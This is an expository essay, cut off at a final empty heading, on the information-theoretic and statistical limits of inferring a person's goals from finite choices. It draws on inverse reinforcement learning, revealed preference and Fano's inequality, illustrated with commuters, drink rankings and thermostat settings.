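# Limits on inferring a person's goals from finite behavioural data

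## From a goal to behaviour and back

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists infer tastes from purchases and job choices. Machine-learning researchers use goal inference when they cannot write an objective down. For example, many people can scramble an egg well, or pick the better of two scrambled eggs, even though nobody has a formula for a good one.

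The principal is the person whose goal an assistant, human or artificial, should serve. The assistant never observes that goal and must infer it from a finite list of things the principal did, chose or rated. Even the best method can recover only part of the goal from such a list. More data would reveal some of what is missing, but the rest can be filled in only with assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

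### A commuter and her route

In this example, the principal is a commuter who drives to work with a navigation app that suggests routes. Her *environment* consists of the states she can be in (place, time, traffic), the actions open to her in each state, and the chances that an action leads from one state to another. Formally, this is a Markov decision process without its reward, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Her *reward function* represents her goal by assigning a number to each step or outcome, such as minus one for every minute, minus five for a toll, and plus two for a stretch along the river. Her *policy* specifies which action she takes in each state, or with what probability, and an onlooker could write it down after watching her forever.

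In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) connect a person's goal to her behaviour through a *planner*, a map from reward functions to policies. The planner contains all of a driver's rationality and bias, including whether she thinks one junction ahead or three, whether she misjudges the rush hour, and whether habit keeps her on the old road. An onlooker sees some of her policy, but neither the planner nor the reward function that produced it.

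Data about her come mainly in two kinds, demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, she drives and the app logs states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that such a log lacks the rewards, which makes the problem an inverse one. In a comparison, the app shows her two routes and she picks one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both as choices from a set of options. The options are the two routes shown in a comparison and all the routes she could have driven in a demonstration, though nobody lists the latter. A thumbs-up also fits this scheme, as a judgement that the result was at least as good as expected.

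A demonstration is more informative than a comparison because the person chooses from a larger set of options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both end at the destination, the choice can rule out that the person likes walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the destination. A demonstrated path also gives information about the destination, because the person could have gone somewhere else. However, the observer has to guess which options were in the set. If the app assumes that the commuter knew about a bypass she has never heard of, it will mistake her ignorance for a preference for the main road.

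### Noisy rationality

People do not always choose what is best by their own lights, so the observer needs a model with room for slips. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule. If the principal has reward function r and chooses from a set of options, the probability that she picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. When the choice is one step in a longer task, the long-run value of taking that step replaces r(c).

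The parameter β, zero or larger, controls how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 every exponential equals one, so all options are equally likely and her choices carry no information about her goal. As β goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the best option, so whatever she picks must be at least as good as everything she passed over. An observer who assumes infinite β would therefore permanently rule out her true goal if she missed her exit once. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiments, that overestimating β does particular harm to the inferred reward. Designers still mostly fix β in advance, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for demonstrations and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) for comparisons.

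The formula is also ambiguous because β and r occur only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β changes no probability. The same choice probabilities can therefore describe someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly or someone who cares mildly and chooses carefully.

With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

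Only the difference in reward matters. If β times the difference is 0, she picks each option half the time; at 1 she picks the better option 73% of the time, and at 3 about 95%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare pairs of outputs from an AI model, commonly uses this formula to turn the comparisons into a reward function.

The exponential form has several derivations, which differ in how they explain the noise. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming only that a person, on average, settles for an option within a fixed margin of the best. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, starts from two requirements: better options are more likely to be chosen, and the relative odds of two options depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available. With three or more options, only the exponential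 form satisfies both. Economists derive the same formula for people who never make mistakes. They assume that each option has some appeal the observer cannot see, such as a bakery the person wants to stop at today. If these hidden appeals follow a certain distribution, the person's choices look random in exactly the proportions the formula gives. For a single choice, the formula is therefore the same whether an unexpected turn was a mistake or had a reason nobody recorded, even though the two explanations imply quite different things about what the person wanted.

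The requirement about relative odds is also the weak point, because it fails when options are near-duplicates, as Pitis concedes. Suppose the motorway and the river road suit her equally, so each gets half her trips. The town then opens a second slip road onto the same motorway. The formula now gives each of the three options a third of her trips, so the motorway's share rises from half to two thirds although her wishes have not changed.

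### What one choice is worth

A *prior* is the set of probabilities an observer gives to the candidate goals before seeing any behaviour, and a *posterior* is the updated set afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the observer computes the posterior by multiplying each goal's prior probability by the probability of the observed choice under that goal, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir applied this procedure to inferring reward functions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

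Suppose the app starts with a 50% probability that the commuter wants speed and a 50% probability that she wants scenery. The motorway is one unit better if she wants speed, the river road is one unit better if she wants scenery, and β is 1. If she takes the motorway, the probability that she wants speed rises to 73%, and a second motorway trip raises it to 88%. With β at 3, a single trip would have raised it to 95%.

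*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and the suit of a face-down card, with four equally likely answers, has two. The formula is −Σ p · log₂ p, summed over the possible answers. Entropy shrinks as the probabilities become more uneven and is zero when one answer is certain. *Mutual information* is how much observing one thing reduces the entropy of another, on average. Learning that the card is red or black leaves two possible suits instead of four, so colour and suit share one bit. The app began with one bit of uncertainty about the commuter's goal, and one trip removes on average 0.16 bits of it at β = 1, or 0.72 at β = 3.

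The card example also illustrates two kinds of ignorance. Someone who glimpses the card's colour in bad light may get it wrong, and more glimpses will correct the mistake. But more glimpses of the colour won't show whether a red card is a heart or a diamond, because both suits are red.

### Where the goal gets lost

An assistant that acts on an inferred goal stands at the end of a chain:

goal → behaviour → record → estimate → action

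The planner turns the goal into behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. If the river road is the only one without a toll, a commuter who hates tolls and one who loves the river will both take it every day. A goal is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Otherwise the observer is left with a *feasible set* of all the reward functions compatible with the behaviour, and more data of the same kind will not narrow it to one.

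The observer does not know the planner either. Perhaps the commuter takes the river road because she believes, wrongly, that the motorway is jammed. A different goal combined with a different belief can produce the same drive. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without assumptions about the planner, any reward function remains possible.

A record of behaviour covers only a small sample of what a person might do. A year of commuting, for example, gives a few hundred trips on a few roads, in whatever weather there was. Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate for guessing the person's goal from such a record, based on how much information the record contains about the goal.

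To estimate a person's goal from a record of their behaviour, the observer adds a prior over goals and a model of how the person plans. Calculation cannot add information about the goal that the record lacks, so if the estimate is more definite than the record warrants, the added certainty comes from these assumptions. Some of them are *normative assumptions* about what counts as wanting something or making a mistake, and behaviour alone cannot confirm them.

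Finally the assistant acts, and the estimate becomes a *proxy reward*, the objective it pursues in place of the true one. A mistake at this point can cause *regret*, which is the value the principal loses, measured by the true goal, because the assistant didn't follow the best policy. A wrong estimate doesn't always cause regret. If an app assumes that a driver takes the river road because he loves the river, when in fact he hates tolls, its advice will be good until the council puts a toll booth on that road.

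### From shopping baskets to reward functions

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states. Economists largely did not adopt the definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, but they kept the method, *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

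Samuelson assumed that the observer knows what the shopper would buy at any prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat took the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains his result that some utility function (the economists' counterpart of a reward function) fits the list if and only if the revealed preferences contain no contradictory cycle. This test shows whether the purchases could have come from a consistent goal, but not which goal. Any list that passes also fits a utility function that is continuous, always rises with more goods, and has diminishing returns. With ordinary budgets, therefore, no finite shopping record can show that a consistent shopper's preferences lack those properties.

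Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that unfolds step by step. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour, which they assumed to be optimal. They described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found that the main difficulty was the size of this set. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then equally good. To narrow the set, they chose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to pick one candidate, but it does not guarantee that the chosen function represents the person's own goal.

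### Predicting, matching, knowing

Under Samuelson's definition, predicting people's choices is the same as knowing what they want. For anyone who thinks a goal lies behind the behaviour, these are different achievements, and there is a third between them.

Prediction does not require a reward function. Imitation learning fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the person acts well. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and so would learn nothing from further observation, but still cannot determine the person's goal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point by giving every action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Under noisy rationality with β at 1, this reward function reproduces her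 behaviour perfectly, but in general it is not her own. In the commuter's case, it rewards a left turn only according to how likely she is to turn left there, so it does not help predict what she will do when the road is closed.

Matching her performance is more ambitious. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes, tolls and kilometres of river, with unknown weights. Two drivers with the same average total for each feature then earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. An app that matches her totals will therefore do about as well as she does by her own standards, without learning what they are. Her mistakes lower the app's performance too. The guarantee that it will match her performance holds only in the environment where she drove. Rawat and Rust recount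 a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to match an expert's behaviour and then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely, but it could develop a new, crawling gait when given a reward function learned by a method that tries to separate the goal from the mechanics of the environment.

An assistant needs to know the principal's goal to do better than she does, or to advise her in circumstances that have never come up. Success in familiar circumstances is weak evidence that it knows the goal. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and Rawat and Rust put the resulting gain in route quality at 16 to 24%. Better routes on existing roads are compatible with many explanations of drivers' choices.

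Those accounts matter when the environment changes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used them to compute the effects of a lower one. But two sets of preferences can fit the data from the high-tax years equally well and imply different effects of a tax cut, so those data cannot show which set is correct.

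## How many bits a finite record of choices can carry

A host wants to know how a guest ranks coffee, tea, juice and water. The guest is the principal, and her ranking stands for her goal. The host can learn it only by offering her two drinks at a time and noting which one she takes. Four drinks allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings. If the host initially gives all 24 the same probability, the entropy of her goal is log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits.

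### Counting the possible records

Suppose a principal makes K choices, each among A options. The record of her choices can then take Aᴷ different forms. Its entropy is greatest when all these forms are equally likely, and in that case it is log₂(Aᴷ), which equals K · log₂(A). Mutual information is symmetric: the record removes exactly as much uncertainty about the goal as the goal would remove about the record. Since nothing can remove more uncertainty about the record than the record has, K choices carry at most

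K · log₂(A) bits

about the principal's goal, or about anything else. The same ceiling applies to behaviour that unfolds over time. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider an observer who watches someone pursue a hidden goal for T steps. The observer can learn at most T times the logarithm of the number of actions.

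A comparison of two drinks has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. Four comparisons carry at most four bits, which is less than the 4.58 needed to identify the guest's ranking, so the host needs at least five even if she never makes a mistake. Five are also enough. The host asks her to choose between coffee and tea, then between juice and water, and then between the two winners. If she prefers coffee to tea, juice to water and coffee to juice, then coffee is her favourite, and the host only has to find where tea ranks relative to juice and water, which takes one or two more comparisons.

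Counting bits gives a minimum number of comparisons, and the number actually needed can be higher. For ranking twelve items, the minimum is 29 comparisons, but the best procedure needs 30. The gap is proportionally larger if the host only wants to know which of four drinks the guest likes most. The answer carries two bits, but finding it takes three pairwise comparisons, because each of the other drinks has to lose at least once before he can rule it out. If he offered her all four drinks at once, a single choice would be enough.

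Long records of behaviour can carry many bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that a person's total behavioural output is near 10 bits per second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the figure, arguing that it fits deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Even at 10 bits per second, sixteen waking hours produce 576,000 bits, while a complete ranking of a hundred drinks takes only 525. So the number of bits alone cannot explain why it is hard to infer goals from years of behaviour. Most of those bits concern something other than the goal, or repeat what the observer already knows.

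### From missing bits to wrong guesses

The host has to estimate the guest's ranking from his notes. The *data-processing inequality* states that the estimate cannot contain more information about the ranking than the notes do, so a better algorithm can only reduce how much of that information is lost. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a short proof. On average, someone who has both the notes and the estimate is at least as certain about the ranking as someone who has only the estimate. But the estimate adds nothing about the ranking once you have the notes, so someone who has only the notes is also at least as certain as someone who has only the estimate.

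The inequality applies at every step between the goal and the action that can carry only limited information. *Harness Evolution as Learning* (2026) applies it to a personal AI agent that stores its user's preferences in a limited memory. If a hundred independent yes-or-no preferences must fit into 50 bits, the agent will get at least 11% of them wrong on average. A proxy reward computed from a record is subject to the same limit, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a lower bound on the information a safe proxy must contain.

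*Fano's inequality* converts missing bits into errors. Let M be the number of candidate goals and e the probability that the observer's guess is wrong. To find out the true goal after hearing the guess, one could first ask whether the guess is right. The answer is worth at most h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e · log₂(e) − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability e. If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, M − 1 candidates remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. Therefore

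uncertainty left ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(M − 1)

If the host wants to be right 90% of the time, e is 0.1 and the right-hand side comes to 0.47 + 0.45 = 0.92 bits. He started with 4.58 bits of uncertainty, so the guest's answers have to supply at least 3.66 bits.

Suppose the guest is distracted and each answer is right only 80% of the time, independently of the others. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means β times the difference in reward is about 1.4. Each answer then carries at most 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits. Dividing 3.66 by 0.278 gives 13.2, so the host needs at least 14 answers. The table shows how the lowest error rate that Fano's inequality allows falls as he collects more answers.

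| Answers, each right 80% of the time | Most bits they can carry | Error rate is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96% |
| 5 | 1.39 | 49% |
| 10 | 2.78 | 23% |
| 13 | 3.61 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 3.89 | 7.1% |
| 17 | 4.73 | 0% |

The host may choose each pair based on earlier answers. Scarlett and Cevher show that this does not raise the limit on what one answer can carry, so the table still holds. Choosing pairs well can only bring him closer to the limit. An answer reaches 0.278 bits only if he had no idea beforehand which drink she would pick. If she likes two drinks almost equally and picks the better one only 60% of the time, an answer carries at most 0.03 bits.

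Fourteen answers may well be too few. A crude method is to ask each question nine times and go with the majority. This takes up to 45 answers and gets the ranking right just over 90% of the time, so the true minimum is between 14 and 45. Fano's inequality is often loose for small problems, as Scarlett and Cevher acknowledge. For example, four error-free answers can produce only 16 different records, so the host can make only 16 different guesses. He will be wrong for at least 8 of the 24 rankings, or a third of the time, but Fano's inequality gives a minimum of only 6%.

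Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove exactly how many noisy comparisons it takes to sort a very long list of n items almost without error. If each answer is right 80% of the time, it takes about 4.43 · n · log₂(n) comparisons, whereas dividing the bits in the ranking by the bits per answer gives only 3.60 · n · log₂(n). The extra comparisons are needed because even checking a finished ranking requires comparing every item with the next one often enough to be nearly sure of each pair.

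The number of missing bits also does not measure how much they matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this point about choosing the best of several training runs of an AI model. A choice among eight runs conveys at most three bits, but a single bit can separate a perfect run from a poor one. Similarly, if the host has only coffee and juice in the house, one reliable answer tells him what to serve, although 3.58 of the 4.58 bits are still missing.

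### Why repeated choices add little

By the *chain rule*, the total information from several choices is what the first reveals, plus what the second adds for someone who already knows the first, and so on. This total is rarely the sum of what each choice would reveal alone. A choice can add no more than the observer's uncertainty about it just before it happens, so a choice the observer can predict with certainty adds nothing.

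If a guest always takes coffee over tea, her first choice shows how she ranks the two drinks, and the next hundred add no information. If she sometimes makes mistakes, independently each time, her first answer carries 0.278 bits and her second adds only 0.18, because the host can partly predict the second from the first. Repeating the question can never yield more than one bit in total, because there are only two possible preferences between coffee and tea. Knowing that preference for certain would still leave 12 of the 24 rankings of four drinks possible.

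Repetition does not correct a mistake that the guest makes every time. For example, she may turn down tea whenever the alternative is water because she remembers one bad cup. If all her mistakes persist like this, the host gets only one useful answer for each of the six pairs of drinks. Those six answers carry at most 1.67 bits in total if each has a 20% chance of being wrong. Checking all 64 possible sets of answers shows that the best possible guess at her whole order of preference is right only 37% of the time. Gu and Xu note that for long lists, too, no method can reliably recover the whole order when the observer can compare each pair only once.

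Unpredictable choices can also be uninformative. If a guest rolls a die to pick her drink, the host can't predict her choice, but it reveals nothing about how she ranks the drinks. A choice carries information about a goal only if the observer is unsure beforehand what the choice will be and the choice depends on the goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured how far the information in behaviour can fall below its maximum. They simulated 50,000 situations in which a person with one of five equally likely goals picks the best of eight actions and an observer sees only the outcome. The choice of action can carry at most three bits, and the goal has 2.32 bits of entropy. On average, the outcome revealed 0.50 bits about the goal. Of the rest, 1.69 bits were lost because the actions had partly random effects, and 0.14 because different goals sometimes called for the same action. The second loss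 was small in these random environments, but they point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching the behaviour reveals at most one bit.

### The same record under a different prior

The figure of 14 answers applies when the host begins with no idea of the guest's ranking. Suppose instead he knows that 90% of his guests put coffee first, then tea, juice and water, and that the other 23 rankings are equally common among the rest. The entropy of a new guest's ranking is then only 0.92 bits. He can guess the usual ranking without asking anything and be right 90% of the time, so he needs zero answers rather than 14, even though the guest's tastes have not changed.

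The 0.92 bits mentioned earlier is the most uncertainty an observer can have left if his guesses are right 90% of the time, and this host starts with no more than that.

The ceiling of K · log₂(A) holds under every prior, but the prior determines how many bits there are to learn and therefore how many are missing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that every information quantity involving the goal is relative to the observer's prior. A claim that a record reveals 80% of a person's values therefore has no definite meaning unless that prior is known.

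The 90% success rate is also an average over guests. The host's guess is always wrong for the one guest in ten whose ranking is different, and he can't discover this without asking. Suppose the host must instead have a 90% chance of being right whatever a guest's ranking is. He would then also be right 90% of the time on average if all 24 rankings were equally likely, so he again needs at least 14 answers. Scarlett and Cevher mostly use this worst-case standard, which does not depend on how common each goal is.

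Even the worst case depends on the list of candidates. A fifth drink raises the number of rankings to 120 and the entropy to 6.9 bits. If the host wants to know how much more the guest likes coffee than tea, the possible answers form a continuum. No finite record of choices will single out the exact value, so he has to decide how much error to accept. The number of demonstrations needed to infer a reward function also depends on how much error is acceptable.

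### An experiment with known goals

Nobody can look up a real person's goal to check how much of it an observer has recovered. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, avoided this problem by having a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play a text adventure as 36 artificial characters. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which classes characters as good, neutral or evil and as lawful, neutral or chaotic. After filtering, the data contained 10,338 games with about 1.2 million recorded steps. They then trained neural networks to identify the character from its behaviour.

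The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100% of the time and recovered 1.95 of its 2.00 bits. They identified the belief system only 34% of the time, against 11% for random guessing, and recovered 0.52 of its 3.17 bits. Most encounters offered three options, so ten of them could carry almost 16 bits, which means the length of the games was not the obstacle. More revealing situations helped only a little. When the researchers raised the share of squares with a test of values from 30% to 81%, the accuracy of one type of network on belief systems rose from 19.2% to 23.0%.

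Starace and Soule suggest that different belief systems can lead characters to act in the same way. For example, one character may help a stranger out of kindness and another because the rules require it. Cruelty is more distinctive, and the best network recognised chaotic evil characters 59% of the time but lawful neutral ones only 23%. Starace and Soule acknowledge that this difference may partly be an artefact of the model's safety training. One character meant to be chaotic evil was offered a share in abusing prisoners, but reported the abuse to the authorities. Some information about the characters' belief systems may therefore never have shown up in their behaviour.

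The paper's subtitle calls the gap between motivations and belief systems "fundamental", which is more than the results establish. By the data-processing inequality, behaviour contains at least as much information as a network recovers from it, so the behaviour here held at least 0.52 bits about belief systems and may have held much more. Starace and Soule say their experiments cannot show whether the missing information is absent from the behaviour or whether their networks failed to extract it. The best network on belief systems had 21.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

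The high score for motivations is also fragile. When the researchers applied the trained networks to games played by three other language models, accuracy fell to around 60% for motivations and 11–22% for belief systems. The characters had the same motivations and beliefs as before, but the networks had learned how one model expresses them. The study therefore gives little basis for predicting how much of a human's values an observer could recover.

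### Does "semantic entropy" limit infinite demonstrations?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can completely specify harm for an AI system. Part of the argument is that, even after infinitely many demonstrations, a learned reward cannot contain more information about true harm than the *semantic entropy* of human values. Young computes semantic entropy by listing the possible meanings of a concept, giving each a probability and applying the ordinary entropy formula. "Harm", for example, might mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage.

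If the bound is about learning which meaning is the right one, it is only the general rule that mutual information never exceeds entropy. It holds for every learner and every concept, including the ranking of four drinks, and it does not show that anything must stay unknown. It also moves in the wrong direction for Young's purpose, because a more ambiguous concept has higher semantic entropy and so the bound allows more information. For a concept with a single settled meaning, the bound is zero because there is nothing left to find out.

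Young's main theorem goes further and states that the information in a specification is always strictly less than the entropy of true harm. Young argues that true harm lies outside the specification and so must contain something the specification lacks. But the guest's ranking also lies outside the host's notes, and five error-free comparisons determine it completely, so notes of those comparisons contain all 4.58 bits. Something external to a record can still be recorded in full, so the proof assumes what it sets out to show.

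A second argument in the paper infers from nonzero semantic entropy that a gap must remain. A coin toss is a counterexample, since it has one bit of entropy and looking at the coin supplies the whole bit. Young concedes that the proof rests on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge. The theorem does not show that one person's meaning is unlearnable, although people do disagree about what counts as harm and a designer may have to decide whose meaning to use.

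Proving a limit that holds even with unlimited data requires showing that different goals can produce the same data. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) does this for archives of passive observations, however long. Suppose two worlds generate such archives with the same probabilities, but the preferred action differs between them. A method that sees only the archive must then choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its chances of picking the right action in the two worlds add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

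The guest could create this situation by always going to a café that does not sell juice. Even if she ordered there forever without a mistake, her orders could reveal only how she ranks coffee, tea and water. That is 2.58 of the 4.58 bits, and the place of juice in her ranking accounts for the other two. The host could get those two bits by offering her juice.

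## How many observations goal inference needs

A heating engineer wants to find a tenant's ideal temperature, which could be any number between 15 and 25 °C. He names two temperatures and she picks one. If she always picks the one closer to her ideal, he learns from each answer which side of the midpoint her ideal is on. He can't determine the exact value from a finite number of answers, so he has to accept an error of up to some ε. If the pairs are chosen at random, he also has to accept a small probability δ that an unlucky set of pairs leaves a larger error. The *sample complexity* of a problem is the number of observations that is enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

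An engineer who chooses the pairs can halve the range with each question, so ten questions narrow it to a hundredth of a degree. If the pairs' midpoints fall at random across the range, a hundred questions narrow it to about a fifth of a degree. Economists and machine-learning researchers have proved similar theorems for much richer goals. The numbers of observations in these theorems mean little on their own, because the theorems differ in what the observer doesn't know at the start, what he samples and what he recovers.

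### Ruling out candidates in advance

The engineer's method works because he assumes that the tenant has an ideal temperature and likes others less the further they are from it. Without an assumption about her preferences, her choice of 20 °C over 18 °C would show only that she likes 20 °C at least as much. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that someone indifferent between all the options could have made any choices. The observer therefore has to restrict the class of preferences he considers before any choice can count against one of them.

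The *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* measures how restrictive such a class is. It is the largest number of comparisons that the observer could choose so that every pattern of answers fits some preference in the class. The tenant could prefer either 18 °C or 20 °C, depending on whether her ideal is below or above 19 °C. With a second comparison, between 21 °C and 23 °C, there are four patterns of answers to consider, but she can't prefer 18 to 20 and also 23 to 21, because her ideal would have to be both below 19 and above 22. At least one pattern is also impossible for any other two comparisons, so this class has VC dimension 1.

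If the tenant could have any preferences over temperatures, every pattern of answers would be possible, however many separate pairs the engineer asked about. The VC dimension would be infinite, and the engineer could learn nothing about the next pair from a hundred answers.

A low VC dimension also limits how much information a record can contain. The midpoints of n comparisons cut the temperature range into at most n + 1 pieces, so the tenant's answers can form at most n + 1 patterns. Her answers to 100 comparisons therefore carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits, whereas 100 unrestricted yes-or-no answers could carry up to 100 bits. The engineer can predict most of her answers in advance, and he needs few bits because his assumptions are so strong.

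### Explaining past purchases and predicting new ones

Afriat's theorem guarantees a utility function for any list of purchases without a contradictory cycle, and an economist can build one directly from the list. He gives each basket i a utility Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which represents the value of an extra dollar on the day the shopper bought it, so that every two purchases i and j satisfy

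Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ · (cost of basket j at day i's prices − cost of basket i at day i's prices)

The economist finds the utility of a basket the shopper has never bought by substituting it for basket j, calculating the right-hand side for every day i, and taking the smallest result.

The resulting function can have a separate flat piece for every purchase, so its description can grow as long as the list of purchases. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2018, first appeared in 2012), Zadimoghaddam and Roth warn that such functions tend to overfit, explaining the shopper's past purchases but possibly failing to predict her next ones.

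Even consistent purchases can leave an observer unable to predict the next one. Suppose the prices of bread and cheese never change, but the shopper has a different budget every week. With 20 dollars she buys only bread, with 21 only cheese, and with 22 only bread again. These purchases contain no contradictory cycle, because the basket from a larger budget is always revealed preferred to the basket from a smaller one, never the reverse. By Afriat's theorem, a rising utility function with diminishing returns fits them. Some function of this kind would also fit any other mixes she bought, so a hundred weeks of purchases do not limit what she might buy with 21.50 dollars. Beigman and Vohra proved in 2006 that the sample complexity is infinite if the observer assumes only that utility rises with every good and has diminishing returns.

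Stronger assumptions make the problem manageable. With *linear utility*, each good has a fixed value per unit, and a basket's value is the sum of the values of the goods in it. Suppose one unit of each good is for sale and the shopper can buy fractions of a unit. She ranks the goods by value per dollar and buys them in that order until her money runs out. If she buys more cheese than bread when cheese costs three times as much, she must value cheese at least three times as highly as bread.

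Zadimoghaddam and Roth's method uses each purchase to tighten an upper and a lower bound on the ratio of values for every pair of goods, which makes about d² ratios for d goods. It needs on the order of d² · ln(d²/δ)/δ purchases before price ratios that fall between its bounds become rare enough, where δ is both the share of future purchases it may get wrong and the probability that it fails. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to the order of d/ε, where ε is the share of wrong predictions, and proved that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For ten goods and 1% errors, ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 92,000 purchases and the second gives 1,000.

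The observer here learns to predict purchases at prices like those he has seen. If cheese always costs two to three times as much as bread, a shopper who values it four times as highly as bread buys the same baskets as one who values it ten times as highly. The observer can predict both shoppers' purchases perfectly at those prices and still not know what either would do if cheese cost five times as much as bread.

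### Closing in on a preference from pairwise choices

Chambers and colleagues aim to approximate a person's preferences, not only predict his choices. An experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, one pair of options after another to learn his preferences over all options, including those she never offers. She does not need to assume a formula for his preferences, but they must be *locally strict*. This means that whenever Bob likes x at least as much as y, there are options x′ and y′, as close as one likes to x and y, such that he strictly prefers x′ to y′. The tenant with an ideal temperature meets this condition. If she likes 19 °C and 21 °C equally, moving one of them slightly towards her ideal breaks the tie. A tenant who is indifferent among all temperatures between 19 °C and 21 °C fails it, because no small shift within that range makes a difference to her.

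Local strictness matters because any two different preferences of this kind lead to different choices for some pair of options. If Alice's options come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she eventually asks about every pair of them, she will reach a pair for which a false candidate predicts the wrong choice. Chambers and colleagues prove that whichever preferences Alice picks from those in the class that fit all of Bob's choices so far, her picks will then approach his true preferences.

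The theorem also requires the class to be *closed*, so that a sequence of preferences in the class cannot approach one outside it. Suppose Bob prefers more money to less, and Alice offers him sums between 0 and 1 dollar but never exactly 0. His choices also fit an alternative in which he likes 0 as much as a dollar, likes some tiny sum least, and prefers more to less from there on. If Alice later offers him smaller sums, she can make the alternative fit again by moving the least-liked sum closer to 0. In the limit, Bob seems indifferent between nothing and any sum. This limit is not locally strict, even though each of the alternatives is. Assuming from the start that Bob always prefers more money rules out all these alternatives.

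Chambers and colleagues also consider the case where Bob sometimes chooses by mistake. Alice draws the pairs at random and chooses the preference that disagrees with the fewest of his choices. Her estimate approaches his true preferences as long as he picks the better option more than half the time in every pair and exact ties almost never come up. She doesn't need to know how often he errs or which pairs he finds hard, as she would if she used the Bradley-Terry formula. She also doesn't need to repeat any question, because she can use his choices between similar options to correct for errors. But if he picks the worse option most of the time over some range of pairs, she will mistake those errors for his preferences.

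With mistakes in the data, the VC dimension determines whether the theorem can promise a number of questions. If it is finite, that number is at most of the order

ln(1/δ) / r²

where r measures how easily Alice can tell Bob's preferences from the most similar candidate that is still at least ε away. If his choices agree with his own preferences 80% of the time and with that candidate 78% of the time, r is 0.02 and 1/r² is 2,500.

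The number of observations guaranteed to be enough can grow very fast as ε shrinks. If a person maximises expected utility when choosing between lotteries over d prizes, and their error rate stays clearly below half, this number is of order ln(1/δ)/ε^(8(d − 1)). With three prizes, halving ε multiplies it by 65,536. This is only an upper limit from a very general argument, and a method designed for lotteries might need far fewer choices.

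Many utility functions can represent the same preferences, so even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences does not determine her utility function. For example, halving every value in a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. An observer who divided his estimate by a larger number after each new choice would always describe her preferences correctly, while his estimated utility for every option shrank towards zero. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that this problem can persist even when a theory allows only one utility function for each set of preferences. They address it by offering gambles that pay money and assuming that people prefer a gamble that pays more in every case. For many standard theories of choice under uncertainty, an experiment that recovers the preferences then also recovers the utility function in the form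 the theory prescribes.

### Matching an expert without knowing her goal

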